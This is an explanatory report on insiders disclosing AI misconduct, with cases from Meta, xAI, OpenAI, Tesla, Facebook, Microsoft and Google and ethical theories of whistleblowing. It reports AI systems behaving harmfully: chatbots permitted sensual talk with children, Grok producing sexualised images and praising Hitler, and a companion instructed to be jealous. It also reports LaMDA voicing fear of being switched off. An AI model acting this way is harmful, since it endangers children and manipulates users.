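# Anonymous disclosure of AI misconduct and the developers who know the systems from inside

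## What anonymous disclosure means and who the insiders are

People who build, test or label data for artificial intelligence (AI) products sometimes learn of harm that users and regulators cannot see, and some of them reveal it while keeping their names from the public. On August 14, 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. The next day, US Senator Josh Hawley demanded in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) that the company preserve its records and hand documents to Congress.

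In his Reuters story, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Horwitz does not say who gave Reuters the rulebook. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies, includes the case in its collection, and its *Anonymous Sources* lists the source as an anonymous Meta employee. AIWI works only from public material, so that description looks like an inference.

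### Insiders, whistleblowing and leaks

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with access to an AI system's internals or to the company's records about it. Insiders include the scientist who trains a model and the hourly worker at a staffing firm who grades its answers, but not a government official who only buys the system.

A whistleblower is an insider who believes that some conduct is illegal, dangerous or deceptive and discloses it to someone who could act on it. The belief can be mistaken. The recipient may be a manager, a regulator, a legislator, or a journalist whose story might prompt one of the others to act. Some whistleblowers use a reporting channel, which is an arranged route for disclosures such as a hotline, a regulator's online form or a support organisation, while others call someone directly.

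A leak is any unauthorised release of internal information, whatever its motive. Some whistleblowing is also a leak and some is not, as a few invented cases show:

- An engineer resigns and publishes a signed essay about why she no longer believes in the company's strategy. Everyone knows her name, but she has revealed no wrongdoing and no internal information.
- A product manager sends a reporter the launch date of the next model because he likes being the one who knows. That is a leak, and the public gains next to nothing from it.
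- A tester tells the company's own safety committee that a colleague deleted failed test results. She has blown the whistle and leaked nothing.
- An executive passes those deleted results to a newspaper in order to ruin a rival. His motive is poor and the information may still matter a great deal.

The usual terms for whether a discloser gives a name are misleading. In a strictly anonymous disclosure, the recipient does not know who made it, as with an unsigned letter or a message from an untraceable account. In a confidential disclosure, the recipient knows the source and promises not to reveal the name. In a named disclosure, the source also makes their name public.

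Newspapers call nearly all their unnamed sources "anonymous", and many readers assume that the reporter does not know their names either, but the reporter usually does. In the Online News Association's *Confidential sources*, Steve Buttry writes that few news stories, if any, use information from people whose identity the journalists do not know. He advises reporters to treat an unidentified tip as a starting point and then find sources they trust. Reuters' *Standards & Values* requires a reporter to name a source to a supervisor who asks on legitimate editorial grounds, and both must then protect the name. It also requires special authorisation for a story that rests on one unnamed source.

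Whoever gave Horwitz the rulebook therefore probably made a confidential disclosure, although AIWI classifies it as "anonymous". Buttry points out that a journalist who has documents can cite them without mentioning a source, and the Meta story cites the rulebook this way. The Associated Press, in *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, requires more: if a story depends on leaked documents, reporters must describe how they obtained them, as far as possible.

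A reporter's promise of confidentiality binds only the reporter, so the employer can still try to work out who spoke. The source's protection then depends on the anonymity set, the group of people who could have been the source given the available evidence. If 40 people could open a file, but the published quotation comes from a draft that only six of them received, the set shrinks to six even though the reporter kept the promise.

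A reader who cannot identify the source of a claim has to look for corroboration, which is evidence that does not depend on that source. Meta's confirmation of the rulebook is a strong example, since the company had good reason to deny the document if it could.

### How companies build an AI product

What an insider can reveal depends largely on their job, and the jobs correspond to the stages of production. The stages below are those of a chatbot, but image generators and other AI products go through much the same process.

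Developers first gather training data, which for a chatbot means enormous amounts of text from websites, books, computer code and, in some cases, users' conversations. They filter out duplicates and some harmful material. The model starts as little more than a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training program shows it the data and adjusts the numbers step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Nobody writes the model's behaviour out as rules, and engineers can't tell from reading the numbers what it will do in a given conversation, so people mostly find out by testing it.

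A model fresh from this process continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers address this with human labelling, in which workers, usually called annotators, write good answers, compare pairs of answers and mark which ones break the rules. The developers then train the model further toward the answers that scored well. AI systems now do much of this grading too, using guidelines that people wrote. Meta's rulebook was one such set of guidelines. According to Horwitz, it defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Annotators can also see real users' requests. In 2025, more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described requests for child sexual abuse material in conversations with its chatbot Grok.

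The next stage is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the company places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. It might specify the chatbot's name, which subjects to avoid and how long answers should be. Editing it is much faster than retraining the model, and one edit can change the product's behaviour for everybody at once. A single person with the right permissions can therefore do a lot of damage, as xAI found in May 2025 when an employee altered Grok's instructions.

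Safety evaluation should happen before release. Testers try to provoke harmful answers and measure whether the model could help someone carry out, for example, a cyberattack. Some work for an independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a company's AI systems or investigates its incidents. The length of testing matters, and so does the version tested, because a company may keep training the model afterwards. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut testing time from months to days.

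Deployment is the release of a model through an app, through an interface that other companies pay to use, or under a contract with a customer such as a government department. Decisions at this stage include the minimum age of users and the filters between the model and the public. After release, the company monitors how the model is used. Software flags suspicious conversations, staff review some of them, and the company decides whether to block an account, change the product or report a crime.

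| Stage | What it produces | Who works on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A filtered collection of text, images or code | Data engineers, licensing lawyers, contractors who write new material |
| Model training | The model's parameters | Research scientists, engineers who run the computing clusters |
| Human labelling | Ratings of answers, and the guidelines behind them | Annotators, many of them contractors, and the policy staff who write the guidelines |
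| System prompt | Standing instructions | Product engineers, policy staff |
| Safety evaluation | Test results and a decision on release | Safety researchers, independent evaluators, the executives who sign off |
| Deployment | A public product or a customer contract | Product managers, sales staff, lawyers |
| Monitoring | Flagged conversations and incident reports | Trust-and-safety reviewers, security engineers |

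Few people see every stage. An annotator may know exactly what users are asking for but not whether anyone higher up has acted on it, while a company lawyer may know about the decision without ever having read a conversation.

### What insiders sign

Most of these people work under contracts that limit what they may say. Companies commonly ask new hires to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids revealing confidential information. Its usual purpose is to keep valuable information, such as training methods, from competitors, but its wording may also cover a failed safety test.

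A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with public facts. For example, a former employee who repeats on social media a newspaper report that the company rushed a release, and calls the release reckless, could breach the agreement without breaking any duty of secrecy.

Equity gives such agreements much of their force. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, or in rights tied to the value of shares, which employees earn (or "vest") over several years. A private company's shares have no open market, so a former employee may depend on the company for a chance to sell them. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by declining to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left.

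Retaliation is harm done to someone because they disclosed, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or a lawsuit. The law forbids retaliation only for protected disclosures, which are those whose content, recipient and good faith meet the conditions that a particular law sets.

### How many cases are known

Nobody has a full count of the insiders who disclose harm at AI companies, and nobody is likely to get one. The most useful list for this report is AIWI's *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories*, last updated in March 2026. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and kept 22 that concerned AI safety risks or frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (each law sets its own threshold for the term). Six are named cases, which began between 2018 and 2024 at companies including Google, Facebook, Tesla and Microsoft. The other 16 reached the public through journalists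 who did not name their main sources. AIWI dates these 16 to between March 2025 and February 2026 and chose them from 30 unnamed cases it tracked over those twelve months.

AIWI's comparison is weak evidence for its conclusion that anonymous reporting is now far outpacing public disclosure, though the conclusion may be true. The six named cases are a selection, with more to come, and AIWI doesn't say how many other named cases it reviewed and left out. A "case" is also closer to a news story than to a person, as one of the 16 has a single source and another has more than 30 workers. The named cases also include some anonymous disclosure, because Kokotajlo's case covers an open letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom signed anonymously.

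Several of the 16 would not count as insider disclosures in the strict sense. For a story about xAI's $200 million Pentagon contract, the "insiders" that AIWI lists are a former Pentagon contracting official and unnamed defence analysts. For a story about the use of Grok to monitor federal workers, they are federal employees and people who knew the operations of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. A story about OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics relies heavily on named sources. Other entries, such as the one on stalled data centre deals, concern business trouble more than danger to anyone. AIWI's summary also contains a small counting error. It attributes six cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but the list has seven for OpenAI, six for xAI, two for Meta and one for Anthropic.

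AIWI is an advocacy group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It also offers insiders consultations and connects them with lawyers, so it has an interest in showing that speaking up works. In its announcement of the collection, AIWI writes that it invited the named whistleblowers to review their case studies, though not all replied, and that it did not ask any of the companies to corroborate the accounts. Many of the entries trace back to news organisations that routinely ask for comment, and Horwitz's story includes Meta's replies throughout, but AIWI's summaries include much less of the companies' side.

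The larger limit is that AIWI's list, like any such list, could include only what became public. It leaves out complaints that managers resolved quietly, tips that reporters could not confirm, and anything people kept secret under agreements they had signed. AIWI reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company concerned. An insider can learn little from this about the odds that speaking out will change anything, because a disclosure that changed nothing would seldom have become well known enough to make the list.

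## What insiders can know that outsiders cannot

Anyone can learn something about a public AI product by using it, and people who test it systematically can learn a great deal. Around New Year 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X got xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people. Three organisations studied Grok without needing a source inside xAI. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, and estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tried Grok with test accounts representing ages 13 to 17, and its head of AI assessments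 said afterwards that Kids Mode did not work.

Their figures could not show whether anyone at X or xAI had foreseen the problem. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The investigation attributed this to two people, and neither Musk nor the companies responded to the newspaper's requests for comment. If the account is right, X went ahead after its own specialists had warned of roughly what happened, and a court or regulator is likely to treat that more severely than an unforeseen fault.

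Outside testing shows what a product does, but learning what the company knew, when it knew it and which alternatives it rejected requires access to its records or staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry, with the public lacking information about data acquisition, safety practices, testing before release and effects after release.

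### Training data and labelling instructions

An outsider can sometimes get a model to reproduce a passage from a book nearly word for word, which is good evidence that the developer trained it on that text. If the model doesn't reproduce the passage, that proves little, because a model retains only a small part of its training data verbatim. An outsider also cannot tell what the company found in the data or whether it removed what it found.

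A lawsuit against xAI shows the limits of what outsiders can know. According to OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that Grok used real images of her abuse to generate new ones. Berg (2026), in *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, describes a further allegation that xAI uses such outputs to train Grok. A victim may recognise herself in a picture, but the claim about training remains an allegation until someone examines the company's data records.

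Annotators are better placed to say what users ask for. In September 2025, the news site Business Insider published a story based on interviews with more than 30 xAI workers. According to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*, 12 of them said they had dealt with sexually explicit material, including requests for child sexual abuse material. AIWI overstates this by attributing the account of abuse material to all of the more than 30 workers. Twelve is still a lot of witnesses, and outsiders could hardly have checked the claim, since deliberately prompting a model to produce such material can be a crime.

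Business Insider also cited a figure from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of such material. According to Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, xAI filed no reports for 2024, a year in which NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI. The figure doesn't show that xAI ignored what these workers saw, because it covers 2024 and they spoke in 2025.

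xAI's later numbers are very different. Answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley in April 2026, the company's Wifredo Fernández (2026) wrote that xAI had filed over 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 already in 2026. Fernández acknowledged that NCMEC had found the reports short on detail in late 2025, and wrote that xAI had resubmitted those concerning 28,255 users. NCMEC has since told Grassley that xAI and the other companies in Grassley's inquiry significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Fernández gives no monthly figures, so the letter cannot settle whether xAI began reporting before or after its workers talked to the press.

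Labelling instructions are even harder to see from outside. Three people told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI at first advised staff to skip sexual material so that the chatbot would not learn to make it, and two said this had changed by summer 2025. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of requests to "undress" someone. Staff are the best witnesses to the instructions, but an outside tester with a few hundred recorded prompts would have better evidence of the compliance rate than one worker's estimate.

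### The objective a system serves

Companies choose a quantity to increase, such as time spent or the number of replies, and judge product changes by it. Users may notice that a chatbot keeps prolonging the conversation, but they can't tell whether somebody asked for that. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk repeatedly championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meetings at xAI. The reporters also obtained and verified source code from Grok's website, in which the company instructed an anime-style companion called Ani to expect the user's "undivided adoration" and to be extremely jealous. Outsiders can sometimes extract instructions like Ani's from the public product, but they have no comparable way to learn which metric an executive promotes in meetings.

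In October 2021, the Washington Post reported from Facebook's internal documents that, starting in 2017, the system that ranks posts had counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. Outsiders had long suspected that the site rewarded anger, but the documents showed the actual weight. They also showed that employees had warned that the weighting could favour divisive posts, and that the company reduced the angry face's value to zero in 2020.

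Personalisation makes the outsider's problem worse, because each person sees only their own version of the product. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a complaint that Facebook's tools let employers show job advertisements only to men. The women affected were hard to identify as plaintiffs. Their lawyer said, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

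### Written rules for behaviour

Before Reuters reported on Meta's chatbot rulebook in August 2025, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the company's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of its sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. To outsiders, any of these conversations could have been a malfunction.

The rulebook showed that explanation was wrong for at least some of them. Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of the Reuters story, reports that the rulebook was titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" and that, according to the document itself, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The document marked sample answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Chatbots could comment on a child's attractiveness but could not describe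 a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or publish a false medical claim about a living royal if they added a disclaimer.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. He also said that Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to share the new version. The public therefore has only Meta's word for what it removed. Calling the passages erroneous is hard to reconcile with the list of departments that approved the text, although a reviewer can approve 200 pages without reading every example. Minutes or comments from the review would show whether reviewers had noticed those passages, but Reuters did not report having any.

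Two people also told Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz about the pressure behind the rules. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, they said Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this.

According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies after the story. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *'Kids Deserve Protection': Hawley Launches Investigation into Meta* (2025), announced an inquiry into whether Meta had misled the public, among other things. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argued more generally that internal rules like these are some of the best documentation of how a chatbot can be expected to behave, and that laboratories should be more open about them.

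### Test results and the time allowed for them

Once a model is public, outsiders can run their own tests on it, but they cannot learn this way which tests the company ran before release, which version it tested, or what it did about bad results.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises what sources told the Financial Times for its April 2025 report on OpenAI's shortened testing. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer and more capable model. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning a model, meaning training it further on specialised material, to test how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, but had done this only with older, weaker models. It also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that developers go on to change.

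One current tester called the haste "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. AIWI points out that in the earlier six-month process, testers identified some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testing for only days would miss such capabilities unless the methods had improved a lot.

OpenAI defended its testing, pointing to automation and maintaining that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's practices "continue to be really rigorous". Automation can shorten a test, so the number of days is weak evidence unless one also knows what the testers did in that time. The charge that fine-tuning tests were missing is more serious, because faster testing does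 not make up for tests that were never run.

Outsiders could see parts of this. The US and UK governments' AI testing institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), had warned that they tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o1 and that an updated version might give different results. The independent evaluator METR had disclosed that it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before release. After the Financial Times story, METR also described its evaluation of o3 as "conducted in a relatively short time", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A careful reader could have become suspicious from these statements. Staff could add how the schedule had changed over two years and the company's reason, which they said was to keep pace with competitors.

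Within days OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it will track catastrophic risks. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories, while the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. In his view, OpenAI had changed its promise to match its practice. The update must have been in preparation well before the newspaper story, so the timing does not show that the story caused it.

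Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage with unreleased models. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in the company's own framework. At that point, nobody outside OpenAI could have tested Astra without the company's cooperation.

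### Incident logs

Lukasz Krupski prepared cars for delivery at a Tesla service centre in Norway, a job far removed from the engineering of Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software. According to AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski*, he discovered in late 2021 that he could open almost any company file, including years of customers' safety complaints. That November he reported to two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla dismissed him the next month, and he then took the files to the German newspaper Handelsblatt.

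Handelsblatt received 23,000 files, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Huge Tesla data leak reportedly reveals thousands of safety complaints* (2023). (AIWI's figure of 2,300 is probably a mistake.) The files contained more than 2,400 complaints of sudden acceleration, more than 1,500 of braking problems and descriptions of more than 1,000 crashes, from 2015 to March 2022. The Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology examined the files at Handelsblatt's request and found no sign of fabrication, Gizmodo reported. Journalists also called customers named in the complaints, who confirmed them.

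Each of those drivers knew about one incident, and some had probably complained in public, but they could not know how many other incidents there were or how Tesla had assessed them. The files included a 2018 presentation that, according to AIWI, showed the company had known for years about the complaints and how serious they were.

A log of complaints is still a poor measure of defects. Tesla delivered about 2.6 million cars with Autopilot software in the period, according to electrive's *Data leaked appears to show Tesla Autopilot malfunctions* (2023), which works out at roughly one acceleration complaint for every 1,100 cars. Some of those drivers may have pressed the wrong pedal. In January 2021, NHTSA declined to open a defect investigation into sudden acceleration after finding that drivers had done so in every crash for which it could review the car's data. The files show that Tesla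 had the complaints, but they show much less about why the cars accelerated.

Establishing why a car went out of control would take data from the car, which the manufacturer usually controls. After a Tesla taxi ran out of control in Bergen in May 2023, the driver blamed the car, but a Norwegian court found that technical information from Tesla did not support the driver's claim. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski wins retaliation case against Tesla* reports that Krupski thought the investigators should have questioned Tesla harder and extracted data from the car's computer themselves.

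Tesla replied to Handelsblatt's 65 questions with a threatening lawyer's letter. It went to court against Krupski, lost, and in December 2024 had to pay him 150,000 kroner (about £10,000) for unlawful retaliation. When AIWI announced its case studies, it credited him with contributing to Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles in December 2023. The evidence for this is thin, because NHTSA opened the investigation that led to the recall three months before Krupski's report, in August 2021, and the recall concerned how Autopilot checks that drivers are paying attention.

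### Internal research on harm

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, US regulators and Congress, and made her name public that October. One of the documents was a 2019 slide in which Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

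The slide mattered because it showed what Facebook's own researchers had told colleagues. Academics outside the company were already studying social media and teenagers, with mixed findings, and the slide was not obviously better science than theirs. It summarised what girls said about Instagram's effect on them, which cannot establish that Instagram caused the harm. When Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that social apps could have positive mental health benefits, he did not mention this finding.

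Facebook did not dispute that the documents were genuine, but argued that The Wall Street Journal had misread them. It said the one-in-three figure referred to girls who already had body image issues. It also said that on 11 of the 12 problems in the study, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. The correction to the headline figure is fair, but body image was the one exception among the 12 problems. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram in September 2021, while the stories were still appearing.

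AIWI writes that Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the European Union's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. She testified to legislators in both places, but only after the European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020 and the UK government had published a draft in May 2021, so she could have influenced only the later stages.

### Shane Jones and Blake Lemoine

A whistleblower can be valuable without having secret knowledge. Shane Jones was a Microsoft engineer who did not work on Copilot Designer, the company's AI image generator. In late 2023 he tried it in his spare time and found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures, sometimes from harmless requests. Any member of the public could have done the same, and CNBC reproduced some of his results before reporting on them in March 2024.

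Because he worked at Microsoft, he knew when the company had learned of the problem. He had reported it internally in December 2023, and Microsoft had referred him to OpenAI, whose model the product used. He told the US Federal Trade Commission that he had urged Microsoft for three months to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. He also told CNBC that, according to colleagues, the team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and pursued only the worst. A tester outside Microsoft could have proved that the pictures existed, but not that the company had known about them since December. Microsoft responded that it had internal channels for such concerns and appreciated his efforts. It never withdrew the product, but it updated some safety features and, after CNBC's report, blocked several of the prompts.

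Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer whose job in 2021 and 2022 included testing LaMDA, a chatbot that the public could not yet use, for discriminatory speech. He came to believe that it was sentient, meaning capable of feelings, and told his managers and then The Washington Post, which published the story in June 2022. Nobody seriously doubted his sincerity or his access, but Google replied that ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. Most AI researchers who commented agreed. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him that July.

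Lemoine's evidence was a set of conversations in which LaMDA produced sentences about its feelings and its fear of being turned off. A model trained on large amounts of human writing will produce such sentences when a conversation leads toward them, whether or not it feels anything. So the transcripts could not show whether LaMDA was sentient, and he had no internal record that could. He told the newspaper that he had reached his conclusion as a priest rather than as a scientist. His access made him a reliable witness to what LaMDA wrote and how Google treated him, but it gave him no special authority on whether the system was sentient.

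### What developers themselves do not know

Because companies divide the work, insiders may not know much even about safety. A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that the details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that staff like them could not tell which promises the company had made, whether it had kept them or who was responsible for keeping them. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety staff at X found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact about Grok. An employee who says that a company never ran a test may mean only that they never saw one, so someone assessing the claim should ask whether they would have seen it. Krupski's case shows that a job title is not a reliable sign of what an employee would have seen.

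Even someone with complete access could not fully explain why a large model gave a particular answer, because researchers can so far trace only some of the mechanisms in its parameters. Engineers can still learn something useful by changing one thing and seeing what happens. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed outdated code and extremist posts by X users. An xAI engineer could test that explanation by restoring the old code and asking Grok the same questions. If the answers came back, that would be good evidence that the code contributed, although the engineer still couldn't say exactly how it led to them.

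Insiders also make predictions, which need different evidence from reports of past events. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* quotes the complaint as arguing that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, including the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. No document could confirm that today, so a reader has to judge Kim's reasoning. But the complaint also alleges, according to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, that the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba misrepresented the model Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that EU rules required. The company's messages and regulatory filings should show whether he did. xAI did not immediately respond to requests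 for comment on the suit.

### A worked example: a hidden score for delivery workers

Suppose that somebody alleges that a delivery app secretly scores its drivers on how readily they accept low pay, and then offers the willing ones less. (A fabricated document made a claim about food delivery look plausible to many people in early 2026.) In an invented version of the formula, the offer in dollars for a trip of *d* kilometres to a driver with score *s*, between 0 and 1, is

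offer = 2.00 + 0.90*d* − 1.50*s*

For a 5-kilometre trip, a driver with a score of 0.2 would get an offer of $6.20 and one with a score of 0.8 would get $5.30. Each driver sees only their own offer, not their score.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' pooled records of offers | That some drivers get lower offers for similar trips, and how much lower | Whether a score causes the gap, and whether anyone intended it |
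| An engineer's access to the code | The formula, its inputs, the date of each change and the name of whoever made it | Whether the company uses the code for all drivers, and the effect on their earnings |
| An auditor's access to code, live data and company messages | The effect across all drivers, and what managers knew about it | Whatever the company withholds or the audit does not cover |

The drivers would first have to rule out innocent explanations. People who accept every job might also work quieter hours or poorer districts, so the drivers would need to compare offers made at the same time and place for similar trips. They could also run an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers declines low offers for a month. If offers to that half rise and the others' do not, the app is responding to behaviour. The drivers still could not tell whether it does so through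 a score, or whether the company designed it to.

The engineer might find the formula quickly and still be wrong about its importance, because companies keep code they no longer use and test new code on perhaps 1 percent of customers. If the app sets offers with a trained model instead of a formula, the model may have learned which drivers will accept less, and there may be no line of code that lowers their pay. The engineer would then need to see the model's training objective and results, and might not have permission.

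An auditor with live data could take a million past offers and recalculate each one with every driver's score set to the same value. The difference between those figures and the real offers would be the score's effect, which the auditor could compare across districts or age groups. Evidence of intent would have to come from another source, such as the message in which a manager approved the change and gave the reason. If nobody wrote the reason down, the auditor would have to ask the people who were present when the change was discussed.

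## When a developer may or must speak, and whether anonymously

An engineer who knows about the hidden pay formula still has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. She has probably signed a non-disclosure agreement, and if she has misread the code she could harm colleagues who did nothing wrong. If she has read it correctly and keeps quiet, drivers go on losing money. She can have a moral duty to speak even when no statute protects her, so the law doesn't settle the question.

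### De George's conditions

The best-known account of when she may speak comes from the business ethicist Richard De George. He worked it out in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn in a rear collision. Some of Ford's engineers knew of the danger, and De George concluded that they had no duty to tell the public. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a page from an engineering ethics course, lists his five conditions. In shortened form they are:

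1. Through its product or policy, the organisation will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat and her objection to her immediate superior, and has concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. She has exhausted the other internal routes, or has used as many as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
4. She has evidence, or can get at evidence, that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
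5. She has good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

De George held that employees may go outside the company if the harm is serious, they have reported it to a superior and they have exhausted internal routes. He held that they must do so if they also have the evidence and a good chance of success. Summaries often lose this distinction. The TU Delft page uses all five conditions to test whether whistleblowing is "justified and even morally required", and Ethics Sage's blog post *When should you blow the whistle* presents all five as conditions for permission. If an engineer meets the first three conditions and has seen the formula but has no copy of it, De George's version lets her speak without requiring it, while the blog's version does not allow her to speak.

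The conditions are mostly based on the harm that disclosure can do. It can drive away a company's customers and put innocent employees out of work, so a trivial harm does not justify disclosure. Superiors come first because they may not know about the problem and can often fix it quickly. A duty to disclose requires more than permission does because the whistleblower suffers for it, and De George did not think anyone had to ruin her career over something she could not prove or that nobody would act on.

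De George's evidence condition requires proof that would persuade a stranger. His scheme lets a developer accuse people publicly without such proof, but one can accept the scheme and still think that she needs decent grounds before she says anything.

### Davis's complicity theory

According to Ethics Sage, the standard theory of whistleblowing rests on a general duty to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice. The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this is the wrong foundation, describing "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule".

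One of his paradoxes is that whistleblowers often suffer heavily, so a duty that applies only when the burden is small would excuse nearly all of them. Another is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm, and an employee who knows this rarely has good reason to expect success. The remaining paradox is that sometimes there is no harm left to prevent. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, had opposed the 1986 launch, and after seven astronauts died he told the official inquiry what had happened the night before the launch. People admire him as a model whistleblower, although his testimony could not save the crew. He prevented a false record, which is a harm in a sense, but hardly the kind De George had in mind.

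Davis proposed that the duty to speak comes from taking part in a wrong. On his theory, a person must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she voluntarily joined, she believes the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and she believes her work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The duty does not depend on her having proof that would satisfy a stranger, on her chances of success, or on whether the wrong injures anyone.

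De George's defenders think that Davis misread the theory and some of the cases. The chance-of-success condition refers to "reasonable cost (all things considered)", which can be large when many lives are at stake. Boisjoly could also reasonably have hoped to prevent the next accident. These replies answer the objections about the burden and Boisjoly's case fairly well. They answer the objection about failure less well, because an employee who expects nobody to listen would have no duty under De George's conditions, no matter how deeply she was involved.

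Davis also treated the standard theory's conditions as sufficient to justify disclosure. On this reading, an employee who discloses without first going to her manager has not necessarily acted wrongly, but she needs a different justification.

### The engineer, the colleague and the contractor

In the invented formula, the $0.90 gap on a 5-kilometre trip adds up to $3,375 a year at 15 such trips a day, 250 days a year. That is a lot of money for someone who lives on the work, but it is far less serious than a car catching fire, and De George gives no exact threshold for how serious the harm must be.

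On De George's theory, the engineer who wrote the formula has a duty to speak if she can document it, her superiors refuse to act, and a regulator or newspaper probably would. She can document it because she has the code, its history and perhaps the message in which a manager asked for it. Her having written the formula is irrelevant on this theory, but on Davis's it is the whole reason she has a duty to speak. She also cannot end this duty by resigning, because the code keeps running after she leaves.

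Suppose a colleague who maintains the app's maps comes across the formula in a shared folder. De George would treat him like the formula's author, provided he has the same evidence. Under Davis's theory, much depends on how broadly we read "contribute". The colleague's software supplies the distance in every offer, so his work does feed the formula, but it also feeds everything else in the app. If he worked on gift cards instead, it would be hard to say he contributed at all, and he would have no duty under this theory even if he had read the whole file. This is the theory's main weakness, because most people would expect him to do something.

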